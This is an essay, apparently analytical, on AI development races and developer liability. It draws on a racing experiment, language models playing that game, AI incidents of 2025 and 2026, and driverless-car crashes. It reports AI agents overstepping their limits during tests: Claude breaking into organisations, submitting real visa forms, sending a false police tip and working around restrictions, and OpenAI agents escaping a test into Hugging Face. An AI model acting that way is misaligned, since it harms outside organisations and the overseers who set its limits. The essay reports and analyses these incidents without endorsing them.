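The table shows how often people played unsafe from the second round on. The last two columns give what each player could expect to earn in a game of average length if both always made the same choice.

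| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Both always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 units | 61 units |
| 60% | 56% | 59 units | 27 units |
| 90% | 56% | 59 units | 7 units |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play safe more often at a 90% maximum risk than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices in the race. To measure this attitude, they asked everyone before the race to choose one of six gambles, from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble didn't predict unsafe play at any level of risk.

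The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum risk after seeing the early results. People in that group played unsafe more often, so the size of the risk made some difference. But raising the maximum risk from 10% to 60% cut unsafe choices by only about 8 percentage points, and raising it further didn't reduce them any more.

After the results refuted their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had just done so. In the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one, depending on which other factors were controlled for. People who played unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later, and people who were behind played unsafe more than those who were ahead.

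That last pattern gave the paper its title, but the evidence for it is weak. Being ahead went with fewer unsafe choices mainly when both players had played safe in the previous round, and this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the analysis. The link disappeared when the player's own last move had been unsafe. Even the link with the rival's last move fell just short of significance in the type of analysis the researchers had originally planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. They warn that they found these associations after the fact, and that one move may not have caused the next.

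People have at least a good reason to behave this way. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, someone who always plays safe can expect about 5 units. Playing unsafe too brings 27 units when the maximum risk is 60%.

### Language models in the same race

In a follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game and compared them with the human participants. Both of the original researchers also worked on this study.

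In the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was lower for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, at 17%, and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, at 22%, and Claude Opus 5, at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Each model's behaviour mostly fell within a narrow range, while individual people varied from almost always safe to almost always unsafe.

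The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was. In races among three to five copies of the same model, adding players didn't steadily increase unsafe play, as it might in Armstrong's race. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five.

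The researchers told some models what sort of executive they were playing. Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised these models' unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. So following a fixed attitude to risk can make a player reckless. The human players, whose attitudes the researchers measured rather than assigned, showed no such pattern.

It is unclear how much of the game the AI systems understood. The researchers tested a separate, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers described the same game in different words. The seven models in the main comparison may well understand the game better, but their choices are still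 weak evidence about strategy and even weaker evidence about companies.

Pham and colleagues also repeated the main analysis of the human data and got almost exactly the same numbers. This rules out an error in the original calculations, but it isn't a replication because they used the same data.

### What is left for risk tolerance to explain

One company can test for six months and another release at once even if both have the same appetite for risk. The prisoner's dilemma and the models of Armstrong, Tan, and Fudenberg and Koh all produce reckless releases without any difference in appetite. The experiment also measured people's appetite for risk and found almost no correlation with how they raced (−0.015). With 341 people, a true correlation stronger than about 0.12 is unlikely.

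The result doesn't rule out a role for temperament. A single choice between small gambles is a crude measure of someone's attitude to risk, and it may not predict how much they would risk with a whole company. Founders of AI companies are also a select group, since people who hate risk rarely start one, and a few founders may be far bolder than anybody in the experiment. But the result is evidence against inferring a company's attitude to risk from its conduct, because a company that cuts its testing the week after a rival's launch may be no more willing to take risks than it was before.

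The experiment is in one respect a better guide to liability than the models are, because the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, much as full liability would. People still chose unsafe development more than half the time, even when a reckless winner had up to a 90% chance of losing everything. That fits the $65 million example, in which a developer that bears the whole cost of its accidents still skips the precaution.

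But the percentages shouldn't be applied to companies. The participants played for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes. They could see exactly how much risk their rival had taken, which no AI company can. They had no customers, board or regulator to answer to, and no victims. An AI company also has options the game left out. It can talk to its rivals, as far as competition law allows, or ask the government to impose the same rule on all of them.

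## Comparing what happened to AI developers after failures

Enough AI systems failed publicly in 2025 and 2026 to allow a rough comparison of which developers got the blame.

A fair comparison would match incidents by type and severity. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the comparison would be another break-in that did about as much damage, not a chatbot that encouraged a suicidal teenager. For each incident, a researcher would first record the developer's precautions and how openly it had reported the failure. The researcher would look up any resulting lawsuits, official action, lost customers and delays to later products only afterwards, because people who know that something turned out badly tend to judge the earlier precautions more harshly.

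Nobody can make this comparison properly for AI yet, because there are few well-documented incidents, hardly any are similar enough to compare, and the companies and their critics often disagree about the precautions taken. One clear counterexample could still disprove a sweeping claim, such as that reckless developers never get blamed, but the comparison can't show how much more blame one kind of developer gets on average.

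### The bias in public incidents

Much of what the public knows about AI failures comes from developers that looked for their own. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic audited 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the three had noticed until Anthropic told them.

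The audit missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, and then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found no other cases as serious. A developer that never checked its records would probably not have known of any break-ins to disclose.

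Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year, two serious and eight trivial. Victims notice the serious ones, which cost the developer $10 million each in lawsuits and lost business. Nobody notices the trivial ones unless the developer reports them, and each trivial one it reports costs it $100,000. The developer that reports everything loses $20.8 million a year, $800,000 more than the one that reports nothing.

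The two developers are equally dangerous and pay the same for a serious incident, but the open one pays $800,000 more in total because its trivial incidents also become public. Simple comparisons of public incidents are misleading here. The open developer has ten and the secretive one has two, which could make the open one seem five times as dangerous. The average cost per public incident is about $2.1 million for the open developer and $10 million for the secretive one, which could suggest that secrecy gets punished. Matching incidents by severity corrects the comparison of serious incidents, but the secretive developer's trivial ones never enter the data.

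This bias has less effect on incidents that outsiders find. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unauthorised actions that AI models had taken on the live internet during its tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The researchers traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they aren't independent failures, which weakens any comparison of the two developers based on these counts.

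The institute had also chosen to give the models internet access, and Mythos 5 was running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs. The result is evidence of how the model behaves, but it shows less about how carefully Anthropic releases its models. Driverless-car companies must report crashes to American regulators, so their record depends less on who volunteers information.

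### Grading conduct in each incident

Each grade in the table covers a developer's conduct in one incident, because the same company can do well in one row and badly in another. "Partial" means the developer took some relevant precautions but left out an obvious one. "Weak" means the main precaution was missing or failed. "Disputed" means the evidence of carelessness comes mostly from people who are suing.

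| Incident | Precautions beforehand | Who made it known | What followed | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude submits forms on real websites, 2026 | Partial | The developer | Police criticism and a White House demand | No live internet in internal tests; changes to training |
| Claude breaks into four organisations during tests | Weak | The developer | Outside investigation, by agreement | Automatic blocking of escape attempts; some training paused |
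| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Disputed | The companies involved | Lawsuit by a nonprofit | Some training and releases slowed or paused |
| Deaths and mental distress linked to ChatGPT | Disputed | Users and families | Lawsuits | Parental controls |
| Grok makes sexualised images of real people | Weak | Victims and other users | Investigations, temporary national bans and lawsuits | Limits on editing photographs |

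Plaintiffs usually have to allege carelessness to win, so they will describe almost any defendant as careless. A researcher who relied on court complaints to judge how careful developers had been would find that reckless developers get sued, whether or not that was true.

### Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got round token or fee requirements for accessing data. It had also used link-shortening services to get round limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe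 than the earlier break-ins.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and found that nothing had compromised its systems.

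In another case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and sent a false tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide detectives. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

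Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Better monitoring could have helped it find the tip sooner, and it could have phoned the police faster after finding it. But a developer that didn't monitor its tests at all would never have discovered the tip, so the police would not have complained about a delay. A company that searches old records can therefore expect criticism for not finding problems earlier.

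Anthropic was still partly at fault. It had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't prohibited submitting forms. Adding that rule would have taken almost no effort. It might not have been enough, since Anthropic says that in most of the incidents Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Still, the company had sent an AI agent to random live websites with an obvious gap in its instructions, and the police had good reason to object.

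Anthropic then turned off live internet access for its internal tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). It also began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026). Turning off access protects strangers' websites but may make the tests less realistic, since a model that behaves well on a simulated website could still misbehave on a real one after release.

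The White House responded the day Anthropic published its report. The Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force on AI, called Anthropic's use of government systems "unauthorized and fraudulent" and told the company to help anyone it had harmed. It also demanded that every AI company immediately disclose incidents involving its models and repair the damage, which it said was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident.

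The task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training, as Hoefer reports. The task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

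Anthropic's disclosure drew harsh criticism, but it also led to demands on companies that had disclosed nothing. If the government enforces those demands, companies will gain less by staying silent about failures they know of, but the demands do less about developers that avoid learning of their failures.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident also began with a cybersecurity test. In July 2026 its agents got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems without permission. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It alleges that about 700 agents took part and gained access to some of the systems that run Hugging Face's service, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

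Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the nonprofit also alleges OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. Proving this could meet the conscious-disregard standard for punitive damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order to prevent a repeat. An order might restrict how OpenAI tests its agents, but it wouldn't by itself make the company pay for the harm.

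Comparing this lawsuit with the criticism of Anthropic doesn't show that the law was harder on OpenAI, because breaking into a company's systems is much more serious than sending a tip that ends up in a spam folder. The official responses aren't comparable either, because President Trump unveiled the Super Intelligence Force only in early October, so it couldn't have made demands of OpenAI in July.

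A closer comparison is between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI announced in August that Irregular, one of its outside testing partners, had mistakenly given OpenAI's models internet access during an exercise. The models then broke into a real website that had the same name as the exercise's fictional company. Anthropic's four break-ins also happened in tests built by an outside partner, which had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access when it was online by mistake. But both developers disclosed what had happened, so even this comparison can't show what either would have avoided by keeping quiet.

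### Whether less cautious releases escape blame

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They and other families allege that the company squeezed months of safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to release it ahead of a rival product from Google. If that is true, it would be an example of the race described earlier. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

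The claims in these cases, including the twelve that a California court has coordinated, remain unproven. The cases show that families will sue a company they believe rushed a release, but they don't yet show that a court will make the company pay. Character.AI settled similar claims before a court had decided whether it was to blame.

Some of the evidence about xAI's caution comes from sources other than plaintiffs. The company, founded by Elon Musk, had offered a "spicy" setting for adult images since August 2025. In late December, users of Musk's social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women and children so that they appeared nearly undressed, and Grok often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

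Officials reacted quickly in January 2026. Britain's media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over sexualised images of her, and another woman filed a proposed class action. X first restricted image generation to paying users, then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

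That is enough to reject the claim that less cautious releases escape blame. But investigations aren't penalties, and the deterrent effect depends on what xAI eventually pays compared with what it gained from fewer restrictions. Unlike most victims of AI, these victims didn't need anyone to trace the harm to its source, because the images appeared in public under the name of the system that made them.

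### A penalty for limiting use

The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military work. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

Two courts ruled differently on designations of Anthropic made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October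 to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The case suggests that a developer can lose a powerful customer by limiting how people use its product, which supports the claim that some buyers prefer a supplier with fewer restrictions. It is often cited as proof that careful developers suffer for their caution, but Claude hadn't failed and nobody was blaming Anthropic for an accident, so the case isn't evidence of who bears the consequences when an AI system causes harm. The majority's reasoning may also worry developers that keep some control over their models after a sale, since that control lets them correct dangerous faults.

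### A precaution that American liability doesn't explain

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 after removing material about cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. American courts could hardly reach Moonshot if someone used the model to attack an American company, so Moonshot probably did not remove the material for fear of their judgments. Chinese regulators, foreign customers or the views of its staff may have influenced it more.

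It is hard to say whether Moonshot was careful, because a grader who looked only at the training would call it a precaution but might call the whole release reckless. Moonshot gave up 9.5 percentage points on the test, but its previous model had scored only 33%, so the new one was still far more capable of hacking. On 4 November it published the model's weights, the trained parameters that let others run and alter it. Anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in, and Moonshot can't recall the copies.

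Moonshot also kept its place in the market despite the precaution. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an independent index of progress, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* If the material Moonshot removed was useful mainly to attackers, ordinary customers had little reason to mind. The deployment race in the previous section rested on the assumption that precautions reduce a developer's sales, but some evidently have very little effect on them.

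### Who got the blame, how soon, and what changed

People blamed developers for serious harm whether or not the developers had disclosed it. Disclosure probably made more difference when the harm was small. Twenty unprocessed visa applications and a tip in a spam folder led to a White House statement, and the public probably wouldn't have learned of either if Anthropic hadn't looked. This gives some support to the claim that blame falls on careful developers, but only for minor incidents and only in the form of criticism. Anthropic also had a legal reason to disclose, which many developers don't have. It filed to sell shares to the public later that month, and hiding known failures from investors can be illegal.

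How soon developers were blamed depended mostly on who could see the harm. Regulators began investigating Grok within about two weeks of the surge in images. The lawsuit over Hugging Face took more than two months, and Adam Raine's parents sued about four months after his death. Philadelphia's police learned of the problem after 81 days and complained within days. A developer whose failures are hard to see can choose when the blame begins or try to avoid it.

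Developers mostly became more cautious after the failures. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training and releases, slowed others, and offered some models to selected partners first, though neither had stopped altogether. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system the company built to block a model's attempts to escape a test and alert a person. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT within weeks of the Raine lawsuit.

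It is harder to say how much of this was due to blame. A company that discovers its agents breaking into other people's computers has reason to fix the problem even if nobody complains, because its next model might do worse damage. Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks isn't evidence either way, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted it. To isolate the effect of blame, a researcher would need to compare developers that found the same fault but faced different amounts of criticism. Developers that found a fault and told nobody would be the most useful for that comparison, but they are missing from the public record.

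## Driverless cars as a worked comparison

Car crashes are harder to hide than an AI developer's failed tests. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo have all had failures on American roads that outsiders examined closely. Each company was rich or had a rich owner, so the four cases can't be used to test the judgment-proof problem, in which companies that can't pay full damages have less reason to be careful.

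The companies differed in who was supposed to watch the road. Uber was testing a self-driving system with an employee behind the wheel. Cruise and Waymo ran cars with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's Autopilot only assists customers with driving, and they must supervise it throughout.

### Uber: the employee took the criminal blame

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

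Federal accident investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the precautions Uber had skipped. Its self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more test cars. It had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, so it knew operators got distracted.

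Uber's system also switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that its braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and ran both systems together. This simple fix probably cost much less than the harm it would have prevented, which would make Uber reckless in the sense used here.

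Prosecutors nevertheless found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation (BusinessLIVE, 2023). The outcome resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, though Vasquez wasn't blameless. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

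Uber did face some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019). It stopped all testing on public roads for nine months, then restarted with two operators per car on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

### Cruise: small fines and a lost permit

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The car braked but couldn't avoid her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it.

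Cruise staff met regulators the next day and tried to play a video of the whole incident. Connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it. A law firm Cruise hired found no proof that staff had meant to mislead officials in these briefings, according to the summary Cruise published.

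The written reports are harder to excuse. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise left the dragging out of its reports of 3 and 11 October and first described it in its report of 3 November. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years, partly because Cruise had by then investigated itself thoroughly and published the results.

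Cruise's fines were small compared with what GM was spending on the business. Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. California's utilities commission added $112,500, the legal maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reports. When GM later closed the robotaxi business, it expected to save more than $1 billion a year, or at least $2.7 million a day, so the fines, about $2.1 million in total, equalled less than a day of that spending. The settlement with the injured woman was larger, at $8 million, according to SFist (2024).

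Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its driverless permits 22 days after the crash, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise then stopped driving nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, and its chief executive left. The law firm called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Another driver had caused the first impact, so if Cruise had given a full account on the first day, it might have looked unlucky as well as at fault.

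It is less certain that the concealment ended Cruise's robotaxi business. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost, the time needed and growing competition (GM, 2024). It had already spent an estimated $10 billion on Cruise, according to IoT World Today. The DMV might also have suspended the permits over the dragging alone, though perhaps not for as long.

### Tesla: a large award, years later

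In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury held the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive, and that Elon Musk had oversold it. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) presents the result as a warning that blaming the driver may not persuade juries.

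Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, a quarter of what the jury awarded (Fortune, 2025). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla maintains that it showed no "reckless disregard for human life" (*Benavides v. Tesla*) and that references to Musk's statements misled the jury. It also claims that a pretrial agreement caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages (Electrek, 2026).

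The case is now before a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked it to overturn the verdict or at least apply a three-to-one limit, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). If the court applied that limit to Tesla's $42.6 million, the total would fall from about $243 million to $170 million.

Even the full award is only about a day's revenue for Tesla. It is also a poor guide to what a typical crash costs Tesla, because courts had dismissed many similar cases and Tesla had settled others. The appeal was still pending more than seven years after the crash, and Tesla had kept selling cars with driver assistance throughout.

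Tesla also discloses less than it could. NHTSA lets companies ask it to withhold three parts of a crash report as confidential business information: the written description, the software version, and whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work. As of 2025, Tesla routinely claimed confidentiality for all three, so the public could see that a Tesla had crashed with driver assistance on, but usually not why.

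Secrecy may have hurt Tesla in the Benavides case. The company told the plaintiffs it couldn't find some of the crash data, but an expert they hired recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything deliberately. The plaintiffs told the jury about the missing data, which may have increased the punitive award.

### Waymo: a ban without an injury

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes data on its crashes and the miles its cars drive. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, Fortune reported in November.

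Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result is stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about three in 270 million miles, too few to show reliably whether Waymo prevents them. Waymo also opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so most of the miles come from slower streets.

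Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways in May 2026, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to fix the problem. In November three more cars entered a construction closure south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to get round a highway patrol car holding back traffic. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). By the end of the month Waymo had issued two more recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, the motoring site Carscoops reported.

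Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It still stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order covers only California, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, freeway rides had been available in only five of its 13 operating areas, and its cars kept running on city streets.

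The DMV's decision looks reasonable because the same fault had come back after a recall, and a construction crew has little protection from a car at freeway speed. A good average record doesn't excuse a known fault that the company has failed to fix.

### Crash counts without miles driven

Anyone comparing these companies needs to know how far their cars drove, but NHTSA's crash reports don't include mileage. The agency had to require Cruise to report it in the 2024 consent order.

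Suppose one company's cars drive 100 million miles in a year and have 200 crashes, all of which it reports, including those in which another driver bumps a stationary car. A second company's cars drive 5 million miles and have 40 crashes, of which it reports 20. The first company has ten times as many crashes on the public record, but its actual crash rate is 2 per million miles, compared with 8 for the second.

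Real counts are easy to misread too. Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. According to NHTSA, Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts between its cars and pedestrians, of which five were collisions and three caused injuries. Cruise's critics and defenders could quote very different numbers from the same records.

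A company can also look worse because it is better at detecting crashes. When NHTSA first published figures on crashes involving driver assistance, in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. Tesla had a great many cars using such a system, and those cars sent it crash data automatically. Some other carmakers might hear of a crash only if a customer complained.

### Where the premise holds and where it fails

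| Company | Precautions | Disclosure | Harm | Penalty | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Weak | Gave investigators its records | One death | Settlement of unknown size; no charges against the company | Nine months without road tests |
| Cruise | Mixed | Left the dragging out of two reports | One serious injury | $2.1m in fines and an $8m settlement | Permits suspended; business closed 14 months after the crash |
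| Tesla | Inadequate, according to the jury | Withholds crash details | One death and one severe injury | $243m, under appeal | No halt in sales |
| Waymo | Strong overall, but a repeated fault on freeways | Publishes crashes and miles | None, according to Waymo | Barred from California's freeways | Freeway rides paused nationwide |

Cruise lost its permits within weeks after keeping quiet about its car dragging a pedestrian 20 feet, which contradicts the idea that companies benefit from concealment. By far the largest known court award was against Tesla, over a system that the jury found defective, so the courts did not treat a careful company most harshly either. Blame also made Uber more careful, leading the company to bring back the second operator in its test cars and Volvo's automatic braking.

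Uber's case supports the worry that a careless company can leave someone else with the blame, at least in criminal law. The Florida jury also put most of the responsibility on the driver, but it still held Tesla liable for its share.

Waymo's case also gives the premise some support. The company with the best published record lost access to California's freeways without injuring anyone, while Tesla's customers could still use driver assistance on the same roads. The difference comes from California law, which requires a permit for driverless cars but not for cars that a human driver must supervise. A company can therefore avoid that scrutiny by keeping a person nominally in charge, whether or not the result is safer. But the DMV wasn't punishing Waymo for being open, since road crews and police could see the cars for themselves.

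The effect on safety depends on what replaced the missing cars. Cruise's departure left paid driverless rides in San Francisco largely to Waymo, much as the Texas bonding rule moved oil production to companies with better records. Waymo's freeway passengers mostly have to go back to human drivers. That change could cause more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's safety advantage on city streets carries over to freeways, which nobody has yet shown.

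Uber, Cruise and Waymo all lost time on the road within weeks of a failure. Tesla lost none, and the jury in Benavides made its award against the company more than six years after the crash, whereas the DMV acted against Cruise in 22 days. Most AI developers don't need a permit to release a chatbot or a coding agent, so a regulator has nothing comparable to suspend. A developer that concealed a failure as Cruise did might face only fines like Cruise's.

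## Changing the liability rule

Most AI developers have no permit that a regulator could revoke, so what a failure costs them depends largely on what victims can prove and how much courts award, both of which legislators can change.

### Who has to prove what

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but in the $1 billion example a solvent careful developer expects to pay $5 million for accidents that its precaution couldn't prevent. Under negligence, the developer doesn't pay for those accidents if courts know what care was reasonable. A solvent careless rival expects to pay $20 million under strict liability, and the same under negligence if its victims can prove that it was careless.

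Some lawsuits against the careless developer may fail because the evidence is inside the company. If more than a quarter fail, the careless developer saves more than $5 million, and its careful rival would compete better under strict liability. That threshold falls to an eighth if courts also wrongly blame the careful developer for half of its accidents. Nobody has measured how often courts make either kind of error in AI cases.

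The comparison changes if the careless developer has only $100 million. Strict liability still adds $5 million to the careful developer's costs, but the careless developer's expected loss is at most $2 million under either rule.

In a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for developers of general-purpose models, but accepts that proving carelessness can be too hard. He proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", which would let a jury infer negligence from a model's clearly flawed behavior alone, such as encouraging a user's suicide, without expert testimony. He points out that experts are scarce because many used to work for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to their models. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took care. That would reward careful developers that keep records, since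 one without records would have little to show the jury. But the doctrine wouldn't help with less obvious failures, such as a plausible medical diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that negligence has a deeper flaw, because courts ask whether a developer was careful in releasing a model but not whether it should have released the model at all. That would leave a victim unable to prove negligence if no known precaution could have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anybody to use. A developer that told a jury nobody could have made its model safe would also risk punitive damages.

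Weil also worries about causation, because a victim who proves that a developer skipped its tests must still show that the tests would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan says American courts often relax that requirement when the carelessness is clear. But he concedes that negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses or emotional distress, so a customer defrauded by a badly tested AI sales agent might get nothing. He wants courts to extend developers' duty of care to such cases.

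### What strict liability might discourage

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for the misuse of models that do far more good than harm. A model that teaches programming very well might teach a novice enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. He doubts that any court would or should hold the developer liable for that theft just because it released a model that teaches well.

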